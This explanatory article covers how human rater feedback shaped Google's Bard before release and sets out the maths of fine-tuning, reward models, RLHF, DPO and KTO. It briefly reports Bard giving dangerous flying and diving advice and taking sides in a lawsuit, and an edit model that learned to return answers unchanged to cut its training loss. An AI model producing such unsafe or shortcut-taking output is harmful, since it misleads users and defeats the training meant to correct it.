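# Human rater feedback used to correct a chatbot's answers before release: tone, neutrality, and rewriting versus rating

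## What is rater feedback, and how was it used on Google's Bard?

Rater feedback consists of the corrections and scores that people give a chatbot's answers so that its maker can train it to answer better. These raters are the company's employees or paid contractors, and they do much of this work before the chatbot's public release. In the best-known case, in February 2023, Google asked its entire staff to help fix Bard, a chatbot it had announced in a hurry after a smaller rival, OpenAI, released ChatGPT.

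### How a chatbot is made

Bard ran on a large language model, a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to follow. Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it a "prediction engine" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google's post opening Bard to the public. The model learns this in pre-training, when a company runs it over a huge body of mostly public text and adjusts it until it predicts the next word well. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* (Bard was later renamed Gemini) gives the example of "peanut butter and", after which the model assigns "jelly" a higher probability than "shoelace". The model does not always pick the most likely word, because that would make its answers dull, so the same question can produce different answers at different times.

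Likely words often form true sentences, but they can also form false ones that are just as fluent. Engineers can't correct a false sentence by editing a stored fact because, as Google points out, a language model is not a database. Instead, a company has to train the model further and hope this corrects the faulty answer, and others like it, without making good answers worse.

This further training is called post-training, and Google describes two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model to reproduce example answers. Experts typically write these examples or review drafts written by a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The company then trains the chatbot so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely.

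In an example from Hsiao and Collins's post, Bard listed easy houseplants and gave the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. A rater who knows the plant could correct the name in a rewrite, which is an answer that a rater has written or edited to replace the chatbot's own. The rater could instead give a rating, which is a judgement that supplies no new text, such as a thumbs down or two points out of five. A rating like a thumbs down doesn't show whether the rater objected to the scientific name, the choice of plants or the cheerful tone. A comparison, in which the rater sees two lists and marks the better one, is also a rating. The better list may still contain the wrong name if both do.

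Raters had worked on Bard's model well before Google asked its staff for help. Bard used a lightweight version of LaMDA, a Google model for conversation. The research paper on the model, *LaMDA* (2022), reports that crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, marked candidate answers against a written set of safety objectives. All the human-annotated data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data, but training on it still improved the quality and safety of the answers by the researchers' measures.

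Google was measuring its own model, but if the result is even roughly right, it helps explain why a company might expect a few hours of typing by its staff to have any effect on a model already trained on far more text. The researchers also acknowledged that the model could still produce answers that did not match its sources after this training, and they left a "long tail" of inappropriate answers to future work.

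### When the feedback comes in

Companies collect feedback at several stages of a release. Contractors can start giving feedback as soon as a model produces answers. Employees then test the unreleased product by using it as customers would, a practice called "dogfooding", from eating one's own dog food (Rowe, 2023, *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot*). Invited outsiders, whom Google calls trusted testers, also get access. Finally, the company opens the product to the public a few people at a time, and their feedback can go into the next round of training.

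In practice, that order isn't always followed. According to the timeline *Google Bard*, Google opened a LaMDA model to public testers in the United States in August 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. It released Bard to trusted testers on February 6, 2023, and began company-wide staff testing only on February 14, so some outsiders used Bard before most Google employees did.

The wish for feedback also influenced which model Google let people use. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, the post that announced Bard, Pichai (2023) explained that Google was starting with a much smaller version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power. This let Google serve more users and collect more feedback, which it planned to combine with its internal testing. A smaller model is generally weaker, though, so testers may spend some of their effort on mistakes that a larger model would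 not have made, a drawback the post does not discuss.

"Before release" can also mean before the release of a new version of a product people already use. Google kept the Bard name but replaced the underlying model, with PaLM 2 in May 2023 and Gemini Pro that December, so the public was using the old model before each new one was released. Google also wanted those users' judgements. Search Engine Journal reported that a Google representative encouraged people to press thumbs down whenever Bard made something up, as one way to help it improve. Unlike raters, these users had not been hired or told what counts as a good answer.

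### The telescope answer

Google had reasons to hurry. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and had more than a million users within five days, according to CMSWire. By December, Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on 18 current and former workers and internal documents.

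On February 6 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard, and the company posted a short animated advertisement for it on Twitter. In the ad, someone asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Coulter (2023) reported in *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* that Bard, in its list of discoveries, wrongly credited the telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took those in 2004, long before the Webb telescope launched.

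Astrophysicist Grant Tremblay pointed out the mistake on February 7. The next day, while Google's executives were presenting Bard at an event in Paris, shares in Google's parent company Alphabet fell 9%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). It is hard to say how much of the loss came from Bard's one sentence about a telescope, because Microsoft had unveiled its own search chatbot the day before and Google's presentation had underwhelmed a lot of people.

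The sentence reads well, and a reader has to know something about the history of photographing distant planets to see that it is false. Presumably several people at Google looked at the advertisement before it went out, and none of them stopped it. A rater who didn't know that history would have let the same answer through, and might even have pressed thumbs up.

### Two emails in one day

On February 15, the day after staff testing began, Pichai sent a memo asking every employee to spend two to four hours that week on Bard, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the memo. He wrote that thousands of testers inside and outside the company were already judging Bard's answers for quality, safety and "groundedness", meaning whether an answer rests on real-world information. CMSWire quoted his request that staff "pressure test Bard and make the product better".

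The instructions for doing so came from Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google Search. Breen (2023), in *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard’s Bad Responses After ‘Botched’ Rollout*, dates his email to the same Wednesday. It included a page of dos and don'ts. CNBC saw the email, and other outlets mostly repeat CNBC's quotations; 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* is among the fullest accounts. As far as outsiders can tell, the wording below is genuine, but it is only part of the email.

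Raghavan said the two to four hours employees spent on Bard would speed up the model's training and, because they would all be using it at once, test how much traffic it could handle.

### What the employees were to write

Google asked employees to rewrite Bard's wrong answers on subjects they understood well. It wrote that "Bard learns best by example", so a thoughtful rewrite would "go a long way" towards improving the model. The lines CNBC quoted include no measurements to support this. The claim was meant to persuade busy employees to write a whole answer instead of just clicking thumbs up or down, and it should not count as a research finding.

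The rules for these rewrites, as 9to5Google and Goodwin, in *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*, give them, were:

- Keep the answer "polite, casual and approachable".
- Write it in the first person, as Bard.
- Hold to an "unopinionated, neutral tone".
- Presume nothing about people from their race, nationality, gender, age, religion, sexual orientation, political ideology, location or the like, and do not stereotype.
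- Do not describe Bard as a person, imply that it has emotions, or claim human-like experiences for it.

Most of this concerns tone, meaning how an answer sounds apart from what it claims. An engineer who rewrote an answer to correct a date also supplied a small sample of how Bard should talk. This is particular to rewrites, because the new text includes habits of style that the writer may never have thought about, along with the correction.

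Two of the rules are hard to follow together. The answer must use "I", but it must not imply that the chatbot feels or remembers anything. If a user wants a novel for the holidays, "I can suggest a few" follows both rules. "I loved this one last summer" is friendlier and arguably more approachable, but it claims both a feeling and a memory, which the rules forbid. A rater in a casual mood could easily write it.

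Google had reason to worry about this fault. According to CMSWire, the company had fired an employee the year before, after he tested LaMDA and insisted that it was sentient; he had reported an exchange in which LaMDA produced the statement that it was a person. In the week of Raghavan's email, users of Microsoft's new chatbot were sharing conversations that 9to5Google described as having gone "off the rails". Google's rule did not eliminate the fault. In July 2024, more than a year later, Google still listed among Gemini's known limitations that it might produce answers that suggest opinions or emotions, such as love or sadness, because the model had trained on language people use to describe their own lives. Google gave no figure for how often this happened, so the fault may well have become rarer since the rule was introduced.

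The quoted lines don't define "neutral". Read literally, the rule covers only tone, meaning no heated language or strong adjectives. Employees who read it that way had no instruction about answers that are flat in tone but still favour one side of a dispute, through the facts they include or a calmly stated conclusion.

### What they were to leave alone

If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or produced something hateful or abusive, employees were to press thumbs down and move on without rewriting the answer.

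Goodwin connected the part about advice with a category Google already used in judging web pages, "your money or your life", which covers subjects on which bad information can damage someone's health or finances. Google did not explain its reasoning, but it probably had to do with how rewrites are used in training, where they serve as examples to imitate. If a software engineer with no medical training writes a confident paragraph about drug doses, the model may learn the doses and may also learn to answer such questions confidently. A thumbs down avoids that risk because it gives the model no new text to imitate.

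A negative rating also carries very little information. On the subjects where a wrong answer does the most harm, Google's staff could report that something was wrong with an answer but not what the answer should have been. Someone else had to write a better answer for the model to imitate.

The boundary also left out some dangerous subjects. One employee wrote in an internal discussion, which Bloomberg saw in screenshots, that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would end in a crash. Another wrote that it gave answers on scuba diving likely to cause "serious injury or death". Advice on flying or diving is not plainly legal, medical or financial, so under the reported rules an employee who was a pilot could have rewritten the landing advice. The rules gave no clear guidance to other employees, who might not have noticed the fault anyway.

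Employees who wrote corrections got a "Moma badge", a mark on their internal profiles that colleagues could see. The top ten contributors in Google's Knowledge and Information organisation would also get a chance to give their feedback to Raghavan in person. The published accounts do not include how Google meant to choose those ten. The method makes some difference because counting rewrites would favour employees who type quickly.

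In the quoted instructions, employees rewrite answers or press thumbs down, but never choose between two answers. Yet Google says it trains its reward model on answers that people have rated relative to one another. If Google's description of Gemini also holds for Bard in early 2023, those comparisons must have come mostly from other people, such as the contractors paid to evaluate Bard's answers.

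### The path of a flagged answer

Google's *An overview of Bard*, by James Manyika, the company's head of technology and society, outlines what happens after somebody flags an answer. First, people review the flagged answer. Evaluators then write a better one in line with a set of policies, and Google adds it to the data used to fine-tune the model.

If a medical answer that an employee marked with a thumbs down followed this path, it went to someone with written policies, and perhaps more time, who wrote a replacement. The model would then learn from that person's rewrite rather than from one by the employee. However, in its outline Google describes flagged answers in general and does not state whether ratings from staff testing were handled the same way as those from the public.

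The outline also omits what Google did with the employees' rewrites. An employee who knows a subject well can still be wrong about it, and two employees can rewrite the same answer in opposite ways. Evaluators may have checked each rewrite against the policies before it was used for training, or Google may have used the rewrites directly. Checking them all would have taken a great deal of labour, but without checks Google would have been training Bard on the unreviewed opinions of thousands of people.

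The later overview of Gemini describes, in softer words, the same basic process, in which evaluators assess the quality of answers, identify possible improvements and suggest solutions, and their feedback goes into post-training.

Google also had ways besides training to keep Bard from giving bad answers. Bard drafted several versions of an answer before showing one to the user, and Google's system checked each draft against preset safety limits and ranked those that passed by quality. Engineers could tighten the limits or change the ranking without changing the model. Someone who asked Bard the same question in February and again in April, and got a better answer the second time, could not have known whether the model had learned from a rewritten answer or a filter had rejected the bad draft. The improvement might also have been chance, since Bard's answers varied from one attempt to the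 next.

### What the testing found, and what followed

By March, about 80,000 Google employees and 10,000 trusted testers had tried Bard, according to a Pichai memo reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). Many of them disliked it. One called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". In February, an employee posted a note to an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted themselves or got simple facts badly wrong.

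These are only the complaints that reached Bloomberg, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Other employees told the same reporters that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The employee who wrote "please do not launch" was judging the whole product, which the dos and don'ts had no place for. The company can use a rewritten answer about diving as training data, but it can't use fine-tuning to act on a judgement about whether to launch, which only a manager can do.

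The managers decided to launch Bard even though members of Google's responsible innovation group had submitted a risk evaluation concluding that it was not ready and could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled the evaluation, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they chose a "limited experimental launch" with more pre-training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

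Google opened Bard to a waiting list of users in the United States and the United Kingdom on March 21, five weeks after staff began testing it. That day Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, asked Bard which side it would take in the US Justice Department's antitrust suit against Google. Bard's answer took the government's side and expressed hope that the court would order Google to break up its monopoly. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that Bard "should not respond in a way that endorses a particular viewpoint on subjective topics".

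So in at least one conversation on its first day of public use, Bard broke a rule that Google had given its whole staff in February. One screenshot is little evidence of how often this happened, and Wong had practically invited Bard to choose. Several explanations fit the episode. Perhaps hardly any employees had asked Bard about the lawsuit, so no rewrite covered it. The rewrites may have been too few to outweigh what the model had learned from public text, which the spokesperson gave as the cause of such answers. Google also may not yet have trained Bard on the rewrites.

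Google has never published the figures that would decide between these, and even the rough number of rewrites is unknown. If all 80,000 employees had given the two to four hours that Pichai asked for, they would have worked 160,000 to 320,000 hours on Bard. At ten minutes a rewrite, the lower figure would have produced nearly a million. But many employees surely gave less time or just chatted with Bard, and the real number could be a hundredth of that. Google did not report how many rewrites it discarded, or how it dealt with those that disagreed. It also released no test of Bard's answers before and after training on the staff's work. Such a test would have needed some care to isolate the effect of the rewrites, because Google was changing the guardrails and continuing the pre-training in the same weeks. On May 10, seven weeks after the public opening, Google replaced the model with PaLM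 2. Engineers can use prompts and their rewrites to train any model, since both are text, but Google has not disclosed whether it used the employees' corrections again.

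## How does a rewrite or a rating change the model?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thought of the film *Casablanca*, and it answers, "I loved it." The chatbot has never watched the film, and the answer breaks Google's rule against claiming emotions. A rater could write a replacement, pick the better of two answers, or press thumbs down. Each kind of feedback changes the model's probabilities for the next word through a different calculation. The formulas below are standard, but the probabilities in the film example are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

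### A rewrite, one word at a time

The rater replaces the answer with "I can't watch films, but critics praised the acting." In supervised fine-tuning, a training program feeds the model the question and then the rewrite, token by token. (A token is a word or part of a word; here each word counts as one.) At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the program looks up the probability of the one the rater actually wrote. From this it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

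loss = −ln(probability of the rater's token)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of 100% has a loss of 0, a token at 50% has a loss of 0.69, and a token at 1% has a loss of 4.61. The loss for the whole rewrite is the sum over its tokens. The first three words might change like this:

| Word in the rewrite | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
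|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90% | 0.11 | 92% | 0.08 |
| can't | 10% | 2.30 | 30% | 1.20 |
| watch | 50% | 0.69 | 70% | 0.36 |

The three losses add up to 3.10 before training and 1.64 after, which means the chance that the model opens with "I can't watch" rises from 4.5% to about 19%.

The program lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. The model computes a raw score for each candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. Each adjustment raises the raw score of the rater's token in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. That difference is 0.9 for "can't" and 0.1 for "I", so most of the learning happens where the rewrite differs from what the model would have written.

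Training on the rewrite also makes "loved" less likely, even though the word doesn't appear in it, because the probabilities of all the words that could follow "I" must add up to 100%. If "loved" starts at 60%, and the other words shrink in proportion as "can't" rises from 10% to 30%, "loved" drops only to about 47%. The model also wasn't trained to recover from a bad start, because the program calculated the loss for "watch" after the rater's words "I can't" and never after "I loved".

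The company therefore needs many rewrites, or many passes over the same ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes fine-tuning on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by the contractors. OpenAI trained on these answers 16 times. The loss on examples held back from training had stopped improving after one pass, which is normally a reason to stop, but OpenAI continued because raters preferred the answers of models trained for longer.

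A model can get better at answering a question while getting worse at predicting one rater's phrasing. The loss is low only for the exact wording the rater chose, even though another answer, such as "I don't see films, though reviewers admired the cast", would be just as good.

The parameters that changed also affect the model's answers about films other than *Casablanca*, and probably about books and restaurants, because the model has no separate entry for each question. How far the change spreads can't be worked out from the loss formula alone, because it depends on the model and the other training examples.

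### When a rewrite is mostly the old answer

Some raters change only a few words of the chatbot's answer. This saves time, but it can teach the model to repeat itself.

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA paid people to criticise chatbot answers and had others edit the answers to address the criticism. They used edits of 14,461 answers to train an "edit model", which takes a question, an answer and the criticism, and produces an improved answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the edit model left about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the criticism pointed out clear room for improvement. The human editors in the data had never done this.

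The researchers suspected that the loss was the cause. It counts every token, and human editors keep most of the original ones, particularly near the start. For example, an editor might change three words in a 100-word answer. If the model initially gives each of the 97 kept words a probability of 50% and each of the three new words 5%, the kept words contribute about 67 to the total loss and the new words about 9. If the model learns to copy, and the probability of each kept word rises to 99%, their contribution falls to about 1. Copying alone then removes almost nine-tenths of the loss, even though the model hasn't learned to make any corrections.

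To fix this, Wang and colleagues also gave the model comparisons, pairing good edits with unchanged answers and with bad edits. They trained a reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning. The edit model stopped returning unchanged answers, but its scores on general tests hardly changed. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its score went from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error.

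Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) anticipated a similar shortcut in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*. They trained a model on texts in which a bad answer came before a good one. Since the two were often alike, the model could copy much of the bad answer into the good one. To keep it from relying on copying, they hid a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

In both cases the model was given the old answer. A chatbot that trains on rewrites is normally given only the user's question, so it has nothing to copy from. But it already assigns a high probability to its own phrasing, since it wrote the original. Training on a lightly edited answer makes the phrasing that the rater kept slightly more likely, including any fault the rater overlooked. The probability of each word changes only a little, for the same reason that "I" moved so little in the table,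 but a long answer contains many words. No experiment by Wang and colleagues measured this weaker effect in a chatbot.

### From a comparison to a score

Now suppose the rater compares answers instead of writing one. The model gives two answers to the *Casablanca* question, "I loved it" and "I can't watch films, but critics praised the acting", and the rater marks the second as better.

This judgement contains no text to imitate, so the company uses it, along with many others, to train the reward model, which gives each answer a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form, where exp is the exponential function and A and B are two answers:

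chance that a rater prefers A to B = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

If the reward model gives the plain answer 1.2 and the gushing one 0.2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the plain answer. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. It is −ln(0.73), or 0.31, if the rater chose the plain answer, and 1.31 if the rater chose the gushing one. In the second case, training would pull the two rewards closer together. If 73 out of 100 raters choose the plain answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the rewards is almost exactly 1. A larger gap would reduce the loss for the majority but increase it for the other 27.

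Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself and isn't a mark out of five. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale so that answers the contractors wrote themselves had an average reward of 0.

The reward model is usually a language model itself. OpenAI removed the final layer of its fine-tuned model, which turns the model's calculations into words, and trained the rest to output a single number. To collect comparisons faster, it asked each contractor to rank between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. When engineers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together in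 one training step.

Raters don't always agree, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this by predicting the chance that a rater will prefer one answer over another. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed about 73% of the time. This differs from the 73% in the example, which is the chance that a single rater chooses the plain answer. Two raters who each have that chance will agree only about 61% of the time, including when both choose the gushing answer.

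### A reward with a penalty attached

Once a company has a reward model, it can use it to train the chatbot without asking a rater about each new answer. In a common version, the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the answer more likely if the score was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. PPO also limits how much the chatbot can change in one step. OpenAI ran this stage for InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The training therefore applied the contractors' judgements, along with any mistakes the reward model had learned, to answers that no contractor had read.

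Companies subtract a penalty from the chatbot's reward when it moves away from the starting model. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike them. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the chatbot to answers that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing into one high-reward answer.

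Call an answer's probability in the starting model p₀ and its probability in the new model p. Training looks for the probabilities with the highest average, over the answers the new model gives, of

reward − β × ln(p ÷ p₀)

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The company chooses β, which sets how strong the penalty is.

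The best probabilities follow from a short argument. Moving a tiny bit of probability onto an answer changes the total by reward − β × ln(p ÷ p₀) − β, where the last β comes from the logarithm itself changing. At the best point, this amount must be equal for all answers. If it were higher for one than for another, moving some probability from the lower to the higher would still improve the total. Since β is the same for every answer, reward − β × ln(p ÷ p₀) must equal some constant c. Solving for p gives p₀ × exp(reward ÷ β) × exp(−c ÷ β), and the last factor is also the same for every answer. Therefore:

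new probability is proportional to p₀ × exp(reward ÷ β)

Rafailov and colleagues derive this result differently. They rewrite the objective as a KL divergence between the new model and the formula above, which is smallest when the two are identical.

In the *Casablanca* example, suppose the starting model answers in the gushing style 80% of the time and in the plain style 20% of the time. The rewards were 0.2 and 1.2, but only the gap between them matters, so we can use 0 and 1. With β set to 0.5, the gushing style gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.80, and the plain style gets 0.2 × exp(2) ≈ 1.48. The weights add up to 2.28, so the plain style's new share is 1.48 ÷ 2.28, or about 65%.

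Raters prefer the plain style, but the chatbot still gushes about a third of the time, and more training towards the same goal won't change that. When it uses the plain style 65% of the time, the average reward minus the penalty is 0.41. If it always used the plain style, its reward would be 1 but the penalty would be 0.80, leaving a total of 0.20, the same as if the model had been left unchanged. With the same raters' judgements, the plain style's share rises to more than 99.9% if the engineers weaken the penalty by setting β to 0.1, and falls to 40% if they strengthen it by setting β to 1.

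The starting share matters just as much, because the formula multiplies it. If the model used the plain style only once in a thousand answers, the same rewards and the same β of 0.5 would raise it to about seven in a thousand. A style with a starting share of zero would stay at zero. A rewrite doesn't have this limit, since supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on words the model thought unlikely. (Whether that makes rewrites better value is a separate matter, which depends on their cost and on the people writing them.)

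The 65% is what perfect training would produce. PPO only approximates it, because all the answers depend on the same parameters and the company can't set each one's probability separately. Changing these parameters can also damage unrelated abilities. InstructGPT's scores on public language tests fell during this stage, and OpenAI experimented with mixing ordinary pre-training text back in to reverse the drop.

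### Skipping the reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because the company has to train a second model and then have the chatbot write large numbers of answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids both steps.

They used the same formula in reverse. If rewards determine the best probabilities, then a model's probabilities also reveal the rewards for which it would be the best model. Apart from a term that depends only on the question, the implied reward of an answer is β × ln(p ÷ p₀). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same question, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that the program can calculate from the chatbot's own probabilities:

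loss = −ln σ(implied reward of the winner − implied reward of the loser)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. At the start of training, the new model is identical to the starting model, so both implied rewards are 0, σ gives 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Once the plain style has risen from 20% to 65% and the gushing style has fallen from 80% to 35%, the gap between the implied rewards is 1 if β is 0.5. The probability is then 73% and the loss is 0.31, the same as with the separate reward model.

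Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Their experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, but the method is still in use. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists much lower complexity and more stable training among DPO's advantages over RLHF.

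DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. In RLHF, the chatbot can write new answers during training and get scores for them. With DPO, the company has to collect another round of comparisons if it wants judgements of what the changed model writes.

### Thumbs and scores

A thumbs down on the answer "I loved it" doesn't give the company a better version or a second answer to compare it with. Bradley-Terry and DPO both need pairs of answers, so neither can use the click directly.

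Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for this kind of feedback, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. In KTO, the quantity that counts as a gain or loss is r = ln(p ÷ p₀), which is positive if the new model is more likely than the starting model to give the answer. The reference point, z, is the KL divergence between the two models, or roughly how much r has risen across the model's answers in general. For a thumbs up and a thumbs down the losses are

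thumbs up: 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

thumbs down: 1 − σ(β × (z − r))

For the thumbs down on "I loved it", with β at 1 and z held at 0 for simplicity, r is 0 and the loss is 0.5 before training. If training halves the answer's probability, r falls to −0.69 and the loss to 0.33. If training cuts the probability to a tenth, the loss is 0.09, and lowering the probability further can reduce the loss only slightly.

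The reference point, z, prevents the model from improving through a sweeping shift in its probabilities. Such a shift could raise r for every answer with a thumbs up, but z would rise too and cancel the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers. Measuring z exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by matching each question in a small batch with the answer to a different question. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. Removing the reference point lowered their model's score on a test of school mathematics by about four percentage points.

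Raters rarely give equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down, and Bard's testers were to submit only thumbs down on medical, legal and financial questions. KTO lets engineers weight the two kinds of rating differently. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good answer 10 to 15 times as heavily. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the good answers, and KTO still matched or beat DPO. Most of their data came from comparisons, with each winner relabelled as good and each loser as bad, an assumption they call naive. KTO still beat DPO when they removed all pairs by keeping only one answer per question. *MR-Align* (2025), a study on making reasoning models more factual, also used KTO, partly because it works with uneven numbers of good and bad examples.

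KTO also shrinks the update towards zero when a thumbs-up or thumbs-down very strongly contradicts what the model has learned so far. This helps when a rater clicks the wrong button, but it also weakens the correction when the rater is the one expert who knew the answer was wrong.

The simplest way to use scores on a scale, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, is to pick a threshold, treat scores above it as good and scores below it as bad, and give extreme scores more weight. With a threshold of three on a five-point scale, the same answer becomes a bad example if a strict rater gives it a two and a good example if a generous rater gives it a four. A company can instead train a reward model to predict the score itself, which keeps more detail but also reproduces the differences between strict and generous raters.

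None of these methods can identify which part of the answer the rater disliked. Suppose the chatbot's full answer was "*Casablanca* is a 1942 film directed by Michael Curtiz. I loved it." The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the program can reduce the loss from a thumbs down by making either "loved" or "Curtiz" less likely, even though Curtiz did direct the film. Only a large number of ratings can show that "loved" was the problem, if answers that name the director without claiming a feeling keep getting thumbs up. Comparisons between two long answers that differ in a dozen ways have the same ambiguity.

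In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark the exact words that were wrong and name the kind of error. They trained three reward models on these marks. One detected irrelevant or repetitive text in each part of a sentence, another detected false or unverifiable facts in each sentence, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. Ordinary RLHF gives a single reward at the end of an answer, but these models gave rewards throughout it, so a false sentence could lower the reward at the point where it occurred.

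The chatbot trained this way did better on all three kinds of error than one trained on ordinary comparisons. In a separate experiment on toxic language, where a toxicity detector replaced human raters, scoring each sentence instead of the whole text lowered the average worst toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. The models were small. The workers often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, and the researchers trained the reward models at the sentence level.

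### One rewrite, used twice

The company can train the model to imitate a rewrite. It can also use the rewrite and the answer it replaced as a comparison in which the rewrite is preferred, with no extra work from the rater.

Supervised fine-tuning and comparison make different assumptions about a rewrite. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that people often improve an answer only partly. If a rater removes "I loved it" but leaves a wrong release date in place, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole edited answer, including the wrong date. A comparison assumes only that the edited answer is better than the original, which is true here.

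Meta combined choosing and editing when it trained its Llama 3 models. When a rater had improved the better of two answers, Meta could rank the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, which gave three pairs instead of one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also describes a variant for teaching the model to use tools such as a search engine. Annotators chose between two messages, or edited one if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from the chosen or edited message.

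A light edit has quite different effects in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Suppose the rater changes "I loved it" to "Critics loved it" and leaves the opening sentence about Curtiz alone. Supervised fine-tuning makes the words of the Curtiz sentence slightly more likely. In DPO they have no effect, because they have the same probabilities in both answers and cancel when the program subtracts one implied reward from the other. The training signal starts at the edit. After that point, training makes "loved" more likely following "Critics" and less likely following "I".

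Training with DPO on an answer and a lightly edited version of it can badly damage the model, even though the edit isolates the fault to be corrected. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and a model can widen that gap by making both less likely, as long as the original falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which may be terrible. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) report "catastrophic degeneration" when they used plain DPO on pairs that differed by one small edit. They tested several alternative losses, and one designed for very similar answers gave the best results on edited pairs.

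In one study, annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked in 277 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ticked boxes to explain why. The model itself then revised each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. Each revision counted as better than the version before it, which produced 1,303 comparison pairs. Human judges preferred the model trained on these pairs to one trained on ordinary comparisons.

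If a person wrote every preferred answer and the chatbot wrote every rejected one, the chatbot could learn other differences between human prose and its own, such as shorter sentences or the odd typo, as well as the correction. Having the model do the rewriting avoids this problem. Misra and colleagues note a related difference from ordinary comparisons, where the model writes both answers, and say that it affects both the theory and the results. However, the model can't make every correction itself. It can remove "I loved it" when someone marks the phrase, but marking the name of a film's director won't help if the model doesn't know who directed the film.

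*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found, through theory and experiments, that DPO's results depend mainly on the winning answers and much less on the losing ones. If that is right, the quality of the rewrite matters more than how bad the original was. A careless rewrite is then a poor example for DPO even if the original was far worse, much as it would be for supervised fine-tuning.

Misra and colleagues get a third kind of feedback from the same edit. They count how many tokens a user inserted, deleted or replaced, and treat a higher total as a sign of a worse answer, assuming that people change bad answers more than good ones. They train a model to predict this total, then use reinforcement learning to favour answers that need less editing. The measure is crude, because correcting a wrong drug dose may take one keystroke, while a fussy user might change every sentence of a good email.

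The researchers trained a separate model with each method and had a program choose among the models while users worked. The program tried every model, tracked how much people edited each one's answers, and increasingly used the one whose answers needed the fewest edits. In two writing tasks, this combination did better than using a single kind of feedback, and it adapted when new users' tastes differed from those in the training data. However, the users were simulated, so the tests didn't account for people who tire of editing and give up halfway through.

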